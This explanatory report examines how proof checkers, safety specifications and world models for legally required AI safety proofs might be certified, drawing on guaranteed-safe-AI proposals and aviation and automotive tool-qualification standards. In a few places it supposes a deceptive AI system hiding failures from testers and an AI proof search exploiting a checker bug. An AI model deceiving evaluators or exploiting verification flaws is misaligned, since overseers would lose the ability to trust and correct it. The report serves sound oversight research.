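# Who would certify the proof checkers, safety specifications and world models behind a legally required AI safety proof

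## What would a legally required safety proof rest on?

A machine-checked safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will stay within stated limits, written so that a computer program can check every step. Engineers have produced such proofs for a few small, critical pieces of software, including the seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. Some AI researchers now argue that governments should forbid anyone to deploy a powerful AI system without such a proof. The proof would depend on a program that checks it, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts. Someone would have to approve all three before a law could rely on the proof.

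### Two founding proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on the fact that proofs are hard to find and easy to check. No AI system, however clever, can prove a false theorem, so people need not trust the system that wrote a proof as long as they trust whatever checks it. An AI system could therefore write a program together with a proof that the program meets a given specification. This is called proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. Manufacturers would then build chips and operating systems that run only programs that come with a valid proof, a restriction that Tegmark and Omohundro compare to a law of physics.

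They model the policy on drug approval. A biotech company must satisfy government-appointed experts, for instance at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before it may sell a new drug. An AI developer would likewise have to show that a potentially harmful system meets safety standards. Tegmark (2023) argued in a short December talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people) should be illegal unless it comes with at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug with no figures on its side effects.

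The comparison with FDA drug approval fits the burden of proof, which falls on the company in both cases, but it fits the decision itself less well. FDA experts judge the evidence for each drug, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want enforcement to be "fully automated", with the decision made in hardware. People would settle the standard and the checker beforehand, but no expert would review individual cases.

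In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, people write the specification, with AI assistance, and AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". They think this is manageable because a checker can be tiny. The one for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. On their account, people need to understand only the specification and the checker. But people would also need to understand what the proof assumes about the physical world. A proof about a drone or a DNA synthesis machine depends on assumptions about how drones and laboratories behave, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves ask for formal models of the hardware and of an adversary's abilities.

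Their argument that proof is the only safe route has the same gap. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI system may find it. This seems right for a finite machine with a complete description, although the proof might be far too long for anyone to write down. But nobody has a complete description of a machine together with the rivers, cities or people it acts on.

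*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and his co-authors, defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. Three components produce these guarantees. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces and checks the guarantee that the system meets the specification, given the world model. Its output is a proof certificate, a proof written out so that a separate program can check it. The proof checker is the part of the verifier that tests a finished proof, and the kernel is the checker's small trusted core.

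Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, described the arrangement as a gate in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview. An AI system proposes an action or a policy. The verifier uses the world model to work out what would follow and compares that with the specification. The action goes ahead only if the chance of a violation is below a threshold. The AI system behind the gate can be a neural network that nobody understands, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. In a toy example of replacing the network, Tegmark and a colleague trained one to add binary numbers, extracted the algorithm as Python code and proved it correct for all numbers. Either way, the guarantee needs a world model, a specification and a verifier.

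Dalrymple and his co-authors grade each component on a scale, from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. A higher level gives more confidence if a team achieves it, but it is harder to reach. Ammann's account of world models illustrates the range. A neural network may contain some representation of the world, but nobody can read it, so nobody knows how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Experts can check an explicit model line by line against the best available science. Ammann argues that testing alone does not produce the kind of guarantee the paper proposes, because a deceptive system might hide its failures from testers and a powerful one would push the world into conditions that no test covered. The three grades also depend on one another, because a verifier near the top of its scale adds little to a world model near the bottom of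 its own.

### An AI system that runs a reservoir

An invented case helps to keep the parts separate. Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a dam. The safety specification is a limit on overtopping, which means water running over the crest of the dam: the chance of it must not exceed 1 in 10,000 in any year. The world model describes how much water flows in each day and how the gate settings change the level. A proof checker then accepts a certificate for the following claim:

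$$\text{for every } m \in M:\quad P_{m,\pi}\left(\max_{t \le 365} h_t > H\right) \le \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Here π is the rule by which the system sets the gates, h_t is the water level on day t, and H is the height of the crest. M is the set of inflow patterns that the modellers thought possible, and P is the probability of overtopping under one such pattern. Every term in the formula is a mathematical object, and none is the river itself, so a proof shows only that this system meets this specification in this world model.

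In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann answers people who doubt that anyone can model the world well enough by arguing that the model has to be conservative but need not be exact. This is why M is a set. A model in which tomorrow's inflow lies somewhere below 900 cubic metres a second can be correct without giving the actual figure. She calls such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it covers everything the real system might do, and probably a good deal that it never will. If the river's true behaviour is one of the patterns in M, the formula's limit of 1 in 10,000 also holds for the valley. Whether it is one of them is a question for hydrologists, which no certificate can settle.

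### How each component could be wrong

The proof would rest partly on the world model. Suppose the dam can absorb two storm days in a row, but a third sends water over the crest, and the records show one storm day in every 200. If the modellers treat each day as independent, the chance that three storm days in a row begin on any given date is 1 in 8 million, or about 1 in 22,000 per year. That is well inside the limit, so the proof goes through. But storms cluster. If one storm day in five leads straight into another, the records still show one storm day in 200, and the yearly chance of three in a row is about 6 in 100, more than a thousand times the proved figure. The proof is still correct, because the mistake is in the model's assumption that days are independent. Had the modellers included clustering in M, the prover would have found no proof for this gate rule, which would have been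 the useful result.

The specification could fail in a different way. It limits only overtopping, so the system can satisfy it by opening the gates fully at the first heavy rain and flooding the town downstream. A specification can also forbid too much. Ben Goldhaber, the other co-author in The Cognitive Revolution interview, gave the example of a self-driving car that must not cross a double yellow line. That rule is nearly always right, but it is wrong when the car needs to cross the line to avoid someone standing in the road.

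An error in the proof checker is different because it makes an invalid proof appear valid. For example, a checker might round every probability to three decimal places. If a certificate adds up 365 daily risks of 1 in 5,000, the checker rounds each one to zero and accepts the conclusion that the yearly risk is zero, when the true sum is about 7 in 100. Such a checker lacks soundness, the property of never accepting a false claim as proved. The dam's operator would see the same approval as for a valid proof.

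The reservoir is an easy case, with one river, a few gates and about a century of hydrology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper and turned down co-authorship, objects in a comment under Ammann's reply that the approach suits only closed, well-understood domains, yet its advocates justify it by pointing to AI systems that act far outside them. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Ammann replies to such critics that engineers can often avoid a complete definition of safety by keeping a simple backup controller ready. The verifier then has to show only that the advanced system never leaves the region from which the backup can recover. Monitors compare the real world with the model and trigger the switch to the backup when the two diverge. At the dam, a simple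 rule-based gate schedule might take over when measured inflow leaves the range in M.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Calling it pointless seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor tests whether it is. He has a point about the word "guarantee", though, which readers can easily take as a promise about the river itself. The backup schedule also rests on assumptions that somebody has to approve.

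### Verification, validation and three kinds of approval

Systems engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, uses the same distinction. Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification. Validation is checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. In this report, validation also covers the world model. The clustered storms and the flooded town are both failures of validation, and even a perfect proof checker performs only verification.

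Approval also takes several forms, and industries use the terms differently. Certification here means a formal decision that a product meets stated requirements. For example, a dam authority certifies the gate system at one dam. Accreditation is an authority's decision that others may rely on a component, or on a body that certifies products. A water agency might accredit one inflow model for every dam in a river basin, or accredit a private firm to certify gate systems. Tool qualification means showing that a software tool is trustworthy enough for its output to count as safety evidence. The proof checker would need this qualification.

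The distinction matters in practice because one accreditation can support any number of certifications. This saves a great deal of work, but if forty dams use the accredited inflow model that assumes storm days are independent, all forty have the same hidden weakness, and one wet month could expose it at all of them. Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a flawed part or assumption.

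### What the law requires now

As of October 2026 no AI law in force appears to require a formal proof of safety. The only enacted statute in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on non-consensual sexual images. American states have gone further by requiring published safety plans and, in Illinois, audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois law has auditors compare each company with its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, complains that under California's SB 53 a company can abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, because it required "reasonable" safeguards, a term that courts and agencies can interpret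 but a proof checker cannot.

A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to the drug-approval model. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release. Tegmark and Omohundro regard such tests as necessary but insufficient, because a test can reveal a danger but cannot prove that none exists. Even with this bill, US law would not require an approved checker, specification or world model.

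### Who would decide

Both founding papers are brief on the question of authority. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the safety standards "would be agreed upon by society", as they say drug standards are. They imagine formal rules for changing the rules, such as a precisely defined voting procedure, with basic human values at the highest level. Dalrymple and his co-authors leave the acceptable level of risk to collective deliberation. Goldhaber described their proposal as partly a governance framework, and noted that self-driving car companies currently choose for themselves how confident they need to be, but that society could make that choice for larger applications.

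Ammann adds that a wide range of people can inspect an explicit specification and object to it. That is an advantage over a neural network whose rules nobody can read. People in the town downstream of the dam could notice that the specification never mentions flooding there, but they could not learn from it whom to complain to or who has the power to send it back.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognize that such a power would attract pressure. In a list of open research problems, they mention regulatory capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, and warn that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. They call for research on "provably compliant governance" but propose no body to approve specifications, world models or checkers.

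## How does aviation decide that a verification tool can be trusted?

Civil aviation regulators have long dealt with a narrower version of this problem. Aircraft makers use software tools to check flight software, and a certification authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has to decide how far to rely on the results. The authority decides this within each project, when a company applies for approval of an aircraft system, and judges the evidence about the company's tools along with the rest of its evidence.

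### The standards and who wrote them

The main standard for flight software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issues it as ED-12C. Although DO-178C is not a law, certification authorities agree that an applicant can use it to show compliance with the airworthiness regulations, according to *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a set of slides from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins.

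Engineers sort flight software into five levels by the harm that a failure could do. A failure could be catastrophic at Level A, cause serious injuries at Level B, significantly reduce the safety margin at Level C, and annoy the crew at Level D. Level E software has no effect on safety. Cofer counts 71 objectives that a company must meet for Level A, such as showing that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. The company can choose how to meet them. Together, the objectives should show that the software implements its requirements and does nothing else. A separate safety assessment, with its own guidelines, is the main check on whether those requirements make the aircraft safe.

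DO-178C has two companion documents that matter for proofs. DO-333 is a supplement that adds, deletes or changes DO-178C's objectives and activities for formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving properties of software, according to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012). It removed the need for companies to justify formal methods as an "alternative method" before claiming any credit for a proof, according to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017). DO-330 covers what a company must show about the program that produced the proof.

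According to the Rockwell Collins slides, anyone could join the committee that drafted these documents by attending, and all participants counted as equal. Brown, Delseny and two colleagues describe the work of the subgroup on formal methods in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. They came from an engine-control company, Airbus, NASA and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Companies that need certificates thus helped to write the rules authorities use to judge their tools. The authorities keep the power to accept the documents and to apply them to each project.

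### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification if a company uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity and nobody verifies its output. If engineers check everything the tool produces, they don't need evidence about the tool itself. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a maker of programming tools, describes qualification as a replacement for systematically checking the output. The tool must give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

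How much evidence the company needs depends on the software level and on what the tool's mistakes could do. DO-178C has three criteria for this:

- **Criterion 1** covers a tool that could insert an error, because its output becomes part of the flight software. The usual example is a code generator, which turns a design model into source code.
- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that could miss an error, and whose results the company also uses to justify dropping other work. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives the example of a proof tool whose results justify skipping certain tests.
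- **Criterion 3** covers a tool that could miss an error, where the company claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least.

| What the tool's mistakes could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
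| Criterion 2: could miss an error and justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-5, the company using the tool writes Tool Operational Requirements, which state what the tool must do for its users, and runs test cases to show that the tool does it. It must also show that a tool of this kind meets its needs. It needs to know how the developers built the tool only at TQL-1 to TQL-4, where Cofer says the tool must satisfy essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself. At TQL-1, the makers of a code generator for Level A software need requirements, reviews, tests and version control for the generator much like those for the flight software it writes.

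Cofer thinks formal-methods researchers overestimate what regulators require of a verification tool. Many researchers care about whether a tool is provably correct, but most verification tools need only TQL-5, which a company can meet with a good set of tests. He does not want the requirement raised, because that would discourage companies from using proof tools. This argument is fair in aviation, where a company can go back to manual reviews and testing. It would be much weaker under a law that made proofs compulsory, because AI developers would have to use the tools anyway.

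*Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes how developers qualified Alt-Ergo for Airbus, which wanted to use it to verify C code on the A350 airliner. Alt-Ergo is a fairly small SMT solver, a program of about 10,000 lines that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true at once. The developers wrote a 65-page description of the modules they wanted to qualify, disabled every other feature and ran about 600 tests. This took two or three person-months, and they would have to repeat it for each new version. Tinelli considers this process infeasible for the major SMT solvers, which have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimised code.

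### A model checker for Level A software

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every state a modelled system can reach. Cofer's example is the mode logic of a flight guidance system, which determines whether the autopilot holds a heading, follows a navigation signal or does something else. One required property is that exactly one mode is active at any time.

Suppose a company uses a model checker on Level A software in place of a manual review of the detailed requirements. The model checker could miss an error but cannot introduce one into the flight software, so it needs TQL-5. The company writes the tool's operational requirements and runs it on models with known answers, including some with deliberate faults. If the company also wants to use the model checker's result to skip some tests of the finished code, criterion 2 applies and the level rises to TQL-4.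 The company then needs records from the model checker's developers, who may not have kept them or may refuse to share them.

The company could instead leave the model checker unqualified and have it produce a proof certificate every time it reports that a property holds. For example, in a simplified version of the mode logic, the property might be that the heading and navigation modes are never both active. Selecting heading mode switches navigation off and cancels any request for it. The pilot can request navigation only while heading mode is off. When the aircraft picks up the navigation signal, navigation switches on if a request is pending.

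The property is true, but it does not follow from itself one step at a time. Imagine a state in which heading mode is active and a navigation request is pending. The two modes are not both active yet, so the state satisfies the property, but the next signal would make both active. The system can never reach that state, and the certificate has to supply the missing fact, which is that no request is ever pending while heading mode is active. Call the property P, and call P together with this extra fact φ. The checker then tests three claims:

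$$I(x_0)\Rightarrow\varphi(x_0),\qquad \varphi(x_0)\wedge T(x_0,x_1)\Rightarrow\varphi(x_1),\qquad \varphi(x)\Rightarrow P(x)$$

Here x is a state of the system, I describes the starting states and T describes the permitted steps. The three claims are, in order, that φ holds at the start, that no permitted step can break φ, and that φ guarantees the property. If all three hold, the property holds on a flight of any length. The model checker may have found φ through a complicated search that contains bugs, but the checker rejects any φ that fails one of the three tests.

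The company therefore qualifies only the checker, at TQL-5 if the company claims credit only for replacing the review, or at TQL-4 if it also drops tests. Qualifying a few thousand lines of stable code is far easier than qualifying a large model checker that changes every few months.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for AI depends on the same split between an untrusted prover and a trusted checker. Aviation engineers have already found a limit to this approach. DO-330's guidance allows a company to use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified code generator, but Pothon points out that this earns credit only for the objectives the qualified tool can check. A tool that compares source code with a design model may show nothing about how long the code takes to run, how much memory it needs or how it rounds numbers, so engineers have to check those by other means.

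### What the Kind 2 study built

NASA funded an attempt at both routes. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, its Langley Research Center started the work with encouragement from the FAA, because formal-methods tools had rarely been qualified. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa studied the obstacles and simulated qualifying Kind 2, an open-source model checker. NASA also funded a parallel study in which Kestrel Technology simulated qualifying two other tool sets and looked at how to reduce the risks when one tool relies on another.

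The Kind 2 team prepared a qualification package for the model checker, then built the certificate-based alternative. Mebsout and Tinelli's *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* explains the method. Kind 2 produces a certificate like the one described above, although some of its certificates rely on several previous steps instead of one. An SMT solver called CVC4 checks the three claims. CVC4 is also too large to trust, so it writes out its reasoning as a detailed proof, which a small program called the LFSC checker tests.

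One remaining weak point was Kind 2's first step, which translates the engineer's model into logical formulas. A mistake there would produce a correct proof about the wrong system. The team therefore also translated the model with JKind, a model checker that a different group had written in a different programming language. Kind 2 then proved that the two translations always agree on whether the property holds, and produced a certificate for that as well.

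People who rely on a result must still trust the checker, which is 5,300 lines of C++, and the 444 lines that define the rules of proof. They must also assume that Kind 2 and JKind do not share a defect that would hide a wrong translation. The team tested the system on problems that Kind 2 could already solve within five minutes. The system generated and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of them, and a complete proof, including the translation, for 60%. Most failures came from gaps in CVC4's ability to write out proofs.

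Mebsout and Tinelli also disclose a more serious gap. The proofs could contain a rule named "trust_f", which derives any formula. CVC4 used it wherever the developers had not yet finished the code that writes out proofs. They described the rule as temporary, but while it remained, a proof that used it did not justify the step where it appeared. A test suite of ordinary problems would probably not reveal this, because the conclusions would usually be true. A company would have to check that no certificate used the rule, which should take only a simple search.

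The experiments also show that proofs are not always easy to check. In early results that Tinelli presented in 2015, Kind 2 took 3,342 seconds to prove a property of a flight model called Pilot_Flying, and an SMT solver took 10,628 seconds to check the certificate. A short certificate leaves the checker to redo much of the reasoning, but one that spells out every step takes more work to produce. In the later paper, the whole process, from proof to checked certificate, took less than ten times as long overall as the proof alone. The overhead has since fallen for some kinds of problem. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the winner of the 2024 hardware model-checking competition, which produces certificates, outperformed a leading model checker that does not, even when checking time was included.

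The team reported that the certificate route was feasible, and its final report proposed ways around the obstacles to qualifying existing tools directly. While the project was under way, Cofer, who worked on it, advised tool developers to separate research into whether a tool is correct from the documents that qualification requires, since the two differ more than researchers expect. He also raised the idea of revising DO-330 for formal methods, because the evidence it requires does not match the best ways to show that such a tool is correct.

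Because the qualifications were simulations, no authority ruled on them for a real aircraft. Moy (2017) wrote in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using the DO-333 supplement, five years after its adoption. He blamed a lack of consensus on how to apply it. Companies may still have used formal tools without the supplement, as the Airbus case suggests. Wagner later reported in *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods* that Collins Aerospace had automated peer review and test-case generation with open-source model checkers in three areas, including flight controls.

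### What this would mean for AI safety proofs

A company can earn credit for a tool only within a project that needs approval, as Cofer notes, so the tool's qualification does not carry over from one aircraft to the next. Vendors reduce the repeated work by selling ready-made evidence. For example, MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* describes a kit that includes documents on the soundness of two of its tools. The user must still list the tool in the project's certification plan and check whether the tool's operational requirements apply there.

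An AI regulator that followed this practice would not accredit a proof checker once for everybody. Each developer would have to show that the checker was suitable for its own system. The rounding checker in the reservoir example shows why this repeated work might be worthwhile. Its fault would do no harm in a project like the flight guidance system, whose certificates contain only modes that are on or off, but at the dam it would hide a 7% yearly risk. Someone who asked which calculations the dam's certificates contained might catch the fault, but it would get through under a general approval based on the flight project.

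DO-333 also requires a company to give evidence that its formal method is sound. According to Cofer, the typical evidence is peer-reviewed academic papers. This requirement does not cover the program that implements the method. DO-333's drafters left that to tool qualification because they did not want to set a stricter standard, and at TQL-5 tool qualification means test cases. A tool could therefore implement a sound method badly, with excellent papers supporting the method, and still pass its tests and accept a false claim. Another concern, raised at a 2015 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, is that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well.

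The combination seems acceptable in aviation, for two reasons. A model checker's result supports only some of the 71 objectives for Level A software, so other reviews and tests may catch what it misses. The tool's errors are also accidental, and an accidental bug affects few results. Neither reason applies well to a law that lets an AI system run because a checker accepted its proof. The proof would replace much of the other evidence, which in aviation would raise the tool to criterion 2 and, for the most critical software, to TQL-4. The certificates would also come from an AI system that searches enormous numbers of candidate proofs for one the checker accepts, and if the checker had a bug, the search might find it without anyone intending it. A few hundred test cases built from ordinary proofs are weak evidence that this won't happen. Regulators would have good reason to demand more than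 TQL-5 for an AI proof checker, even though Cofer is probably right that aviation should not.

A small checker also leaves some questions open. Tinelli lists nine things that people must trust when they rely on an ordinary model checker, including the algorithms, the compiler and the external libraries. Certificates reduce the list to five, but people must still trust that the model and the stated properties accurately describe the real system.

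### Two tools in place of one

Engineers who cannot qualify a tool sometimes propose using two, reasoning that two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each tool misses a certain kind of error once in 100 cases, and their misses are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000, but if they contain the same faulty library, both may still miss it once in 100. DO-330's guidance therefore calls for measures against shared errors, such as separate development teams or different technical approaches. Pothon adds that the tools cannot share components such as libraries, and that writing both in the same programming language may disqualify them because they would rely on the same compiler.

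In Pothon's analysis, the benefit of using two dissimilar tools depends on the criterion. For a proof tool that justifies dropping tests on Level A or B software, a company might qualify two tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4, which helps when a vendor will not release its development records. For a code generator at Level A, the company might leave the original generator unqualified and qualify a second generator and a comparison program at TQL-5, instead of qualifying a single generator at TQL-1. Two versions of the code could match and still both break a requirement, so the comparison has to test much more than whether they match. Pothon says the approach has worked for simple outputs such as configuration files, but that functional code usually needs several tools and manual reviews as well.

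He sees no saving in using two tools instead of one if the tools could only miss an error. Unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used, which he writes as n × 0 = 0. One of the two must therefore have TQL-5, which is all that a single tool would have needed. He concedes that two unqualified tools may still help to find errors, and that some projects have won acceptance for them in simple tasks, such as comparing two files.

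Others disagree, and the standards do not settle the matter. DO-330 gives dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method of qualification, but doesn't say what they replace. Pothon thinks the example is a mistake, because using two tools usually changes the company's process, and therefore the need for qualification, rather than providing another way to qualify a tool. He raised the subject at the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a discussion group for users of these standards, but the members could not reach a consensus and the proposal for a joint paper was withdrawn. He advises companies to put their case to the authority early, since different authorities may answer differently. Cofer asks whether either of two model checkers that check each other's results needs qualification, and answers "Probably".

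For an AI safety proof, a second checker would make a false acceptance less likely if its developers had worked independently. It would not catch a flawed specification or world model, such as the one that treats storm days as independent, because both checkers would receive the same flawed input.

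## How do car and industrial safety standards qualify tools, and would their rules fit AI proof checkers?

In aviation, a state authority judges the evidence about a company's tools. Makers of cars and industrial equipment mostly decide for themselves whether to trust a tool, often with the help of a certificate from a private testing company. They follow two main standards. ISO 26262 covers the electronics in road vehicles. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in general, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant. Under both, a company classifies each tool and then gathers the evidence required for its class.

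### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

The rules for tools are in clause 11 of part 8. According to Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (2021), the company first records the tool's version, its settings, its task, the computer it will run on and the highest safety level of the parts it will help to build. These automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the most demanding.

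The company then rates the tool on two scales. Tool impact is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 if it can do either. Tool error detection is how confident the company is that its process will prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown. *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a slide deck from the German testing company TÜV SÜD, describes TD3 as "detection by coincidence".

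Together the ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always at TCL1, and a TI2 tool's TCL number matches its TD number. At TCL1 the company need not qualify the tool. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence and Bagnara describes it as low, but they mean the same rule. Bagnara is describing how much confidence the company needs in the tool itself, which is little if other checks would catch its errors.

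The detection rating can be hard to judge for a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler is a TI2 tool because it could mistranslate the program. Tests of the finished program might catch this, but Bagnara gives an example of a short loop for which a single test runs every line of the source, yet misses branches that the compiler adds when it optimises the loop for speed. He reports that tests with full coverage of the source, by a demanding measure, cover only 50% to 80% of the machine code, so a company that relies on them would struggle to justify TD1.

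A tool at TCL2 or TCL3 needs qualification, and the standard accepts four methods. The company can point to earlier use of the tool for the same purpose in a comparable environment, with a systematic log of known errors. It can assess how the vendor developed the tool. It can validate the tool by testing it against its requirements, including under abnormal conditions. Or it can use a tool that the vendor developed according to a safety standard.

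TÜV SÜD lists a weakness for each qualification method. Past use may not be comparable, because tools change often and companies use them differently. Assessing the vendor requires an audit, and another for every new version. Validation needs a test suite that matches the company's own uses, which Bagnara puts at tens of thousands of tests for a compiler. No safety standard fully fits tool development, so a vendor has to select the relevant parts of one.

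The standard's ratings of the methods change as the danger rises. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL A or B, it highly recommends a record of use or an assessment of the vendor's process. At ASIL C and D, it only recommends these methods, and highly recommends validation or development to a safety standard instead. For a TCL2 tool, this change happens only at ASIL D. A good track record therefore carries less weight when a company depends heavily on a tool in a dangerous part of the car.

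### The three classes of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts tools by what they produce. A slide set for the testing company UL Solutions, also titled *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), gives the definitions and examples. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the running software. A T2 tool, such as a program that analyses source code for defects, can miss an error but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as an optimising compiler, produces output that becomes part of the software. AbsInt, which makes code-analysis tools, lists theorem-proving assistants among the verification tools that the standard covers.

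T2 and T3 tools must have a specification. The company also needs evidence, from use or validation, that a T3 tool meets its specification. The company must qualify each new version.

EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because its requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not rise with the safety integrity level (SIL), the standard's scale from 1 to 4 for how reliable a safety function must be. A T2 tool is subject to much the same rules whether it checks a minor alarm or a refinery's shutdown system. The standard also does not require companies to assess the risk from a tool's errors.

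A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to completion. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the software part, adds a compulsory annex on confidence in tools. According to EL-Sayed, the draft will have companies choose one of four levels of evidence based on the tool's possible impact, the SIL and the chance of catching the tool's errors, much as in ISO 26262. The vote on part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until then.

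### What a private certificate covers

TÜV SÜD also certifies tools, which saves each user from gathering all the evidence again. Its examiners look at the vendor's development process, validate the tool's main uses and consider past use where they can. The certificate covers only the versions it names, and the user must follow the tool's manual. A company must do its own classification for any use the manual does not list.

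Ferrocene, a version of the compiler for the programming language Rust, shows how narrow a tool's qualification can be. Its maker, the Berlin consultancy Ferrous Systems, had to supply requirements, a specification, tests matched to it and records of the development process. Florian and Pietro announced the first TÜV SÜD certificate in *Officially Qualified* in late 2023. It covered version 23.06.0, which used Rust 1.68, for work up to ASIL D and SIL 4. A year later, release 24.11 was qualified for only four combinations of processor and operating environment, according to Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene achieves IEC 62304 qualification*.

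The certificate also leaves out much of what programmers normally use with the compiler. Ferrous Systems' *What is Ferrocene?* explains that cargo, the usual program for assembling Rust projects, is not qualified, partly because it connects to the internet. Rust's core library, the basic functions nearly every Rust program relies on, needed its own certificate. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.02.0 now available!* reports that TÜV SÜD had certified 5,169 of the library's functions by that release, up from 2,903, but only to SIL 2 and ASIL B. A car maker building an ASIL D part could therefore rely on the compiler's certificate but still need its own evidence for the library. The same post lists the compiler at SIL 3, while the first announcement listed it at SIL 4, and does not explain the difference.

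Users each pay €240 a year for ready-built compilers and the qualification documents. Florian and Pietro do not mention the certifier's fee. A toolmaker normally commissions its certificate and recovers the cost from customers, which gives the certifier a commercial reason to keep the toolmaker happy.

Ferrous Systems' *The Ferrocene Language Specification is here* explains that the specification describes how the existing compiler behaves, and that if the two disagree, the company will change the specification. This is reasonable for a language whose main compiler came before any such specification, but it weakens the evidence that the compiler meets its specification. A proof checker should offer stronger evidence because the rules of its logic exist independently of the program. If the checker accepts an invalid proof, rewriting the rules would not fix the error.

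Bagnara thinks the idea of a certified tool is a "marketing hoax", because a company can qualify a tool only in the setting where it uses that tool, and the company keeps final responsibility. He is chief technology officer of BUGSENG, a tool vendor, and recommends the qualification kits that vendors supply. But his point about responsibility is sound, and Ferrous Systems has itself written that blanket certification of a compiler is often impossible. TÜV SÜD's restrictions on versions and uses are also consistent with Bagnara's view. The danger is that an AI law would treat a certificate as sufficient.

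### Where an AI proof checker would fall

Suppose an AI developer uses a proof checker to check the safety proof for a system that controls a car or a chemical plant. The checker cannot insert an error into the system, but it can accept an invalid proof. The table shows where the checker falls in each scheme, with the aviation tool standard DO-330 for comparison.

| Scheme | Class of the checker | Evidence required | Who decides | Does approval carry over to the next product? |
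|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL3 if nothing else would catch a false acceptance; TCL1 if another check very probably would | At TCL3 and ASIL D, mainly validation or development to a safety standard; at TCL1, none | The company using it, with an independent review | Only for the same version, settings and use |
| IEC 61508, second edition | T2 | A specification and a justification for choosing the tool | The company using it | The evidence can, but each new version needs qualification |
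| IEC 61508, draft third edition | At SIL 4, the third of four levels if nothing else would catch a false acceptance | Usage plan, manual, and records of the tool's specification and verification | The company using it | Only for the same use, which the company must classify |
| DO-330 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the proof replaces other work on the most critical software | Operational requirements and tests; at TQL-4, development records as well | The certification authority | No, each project must claim credit again |

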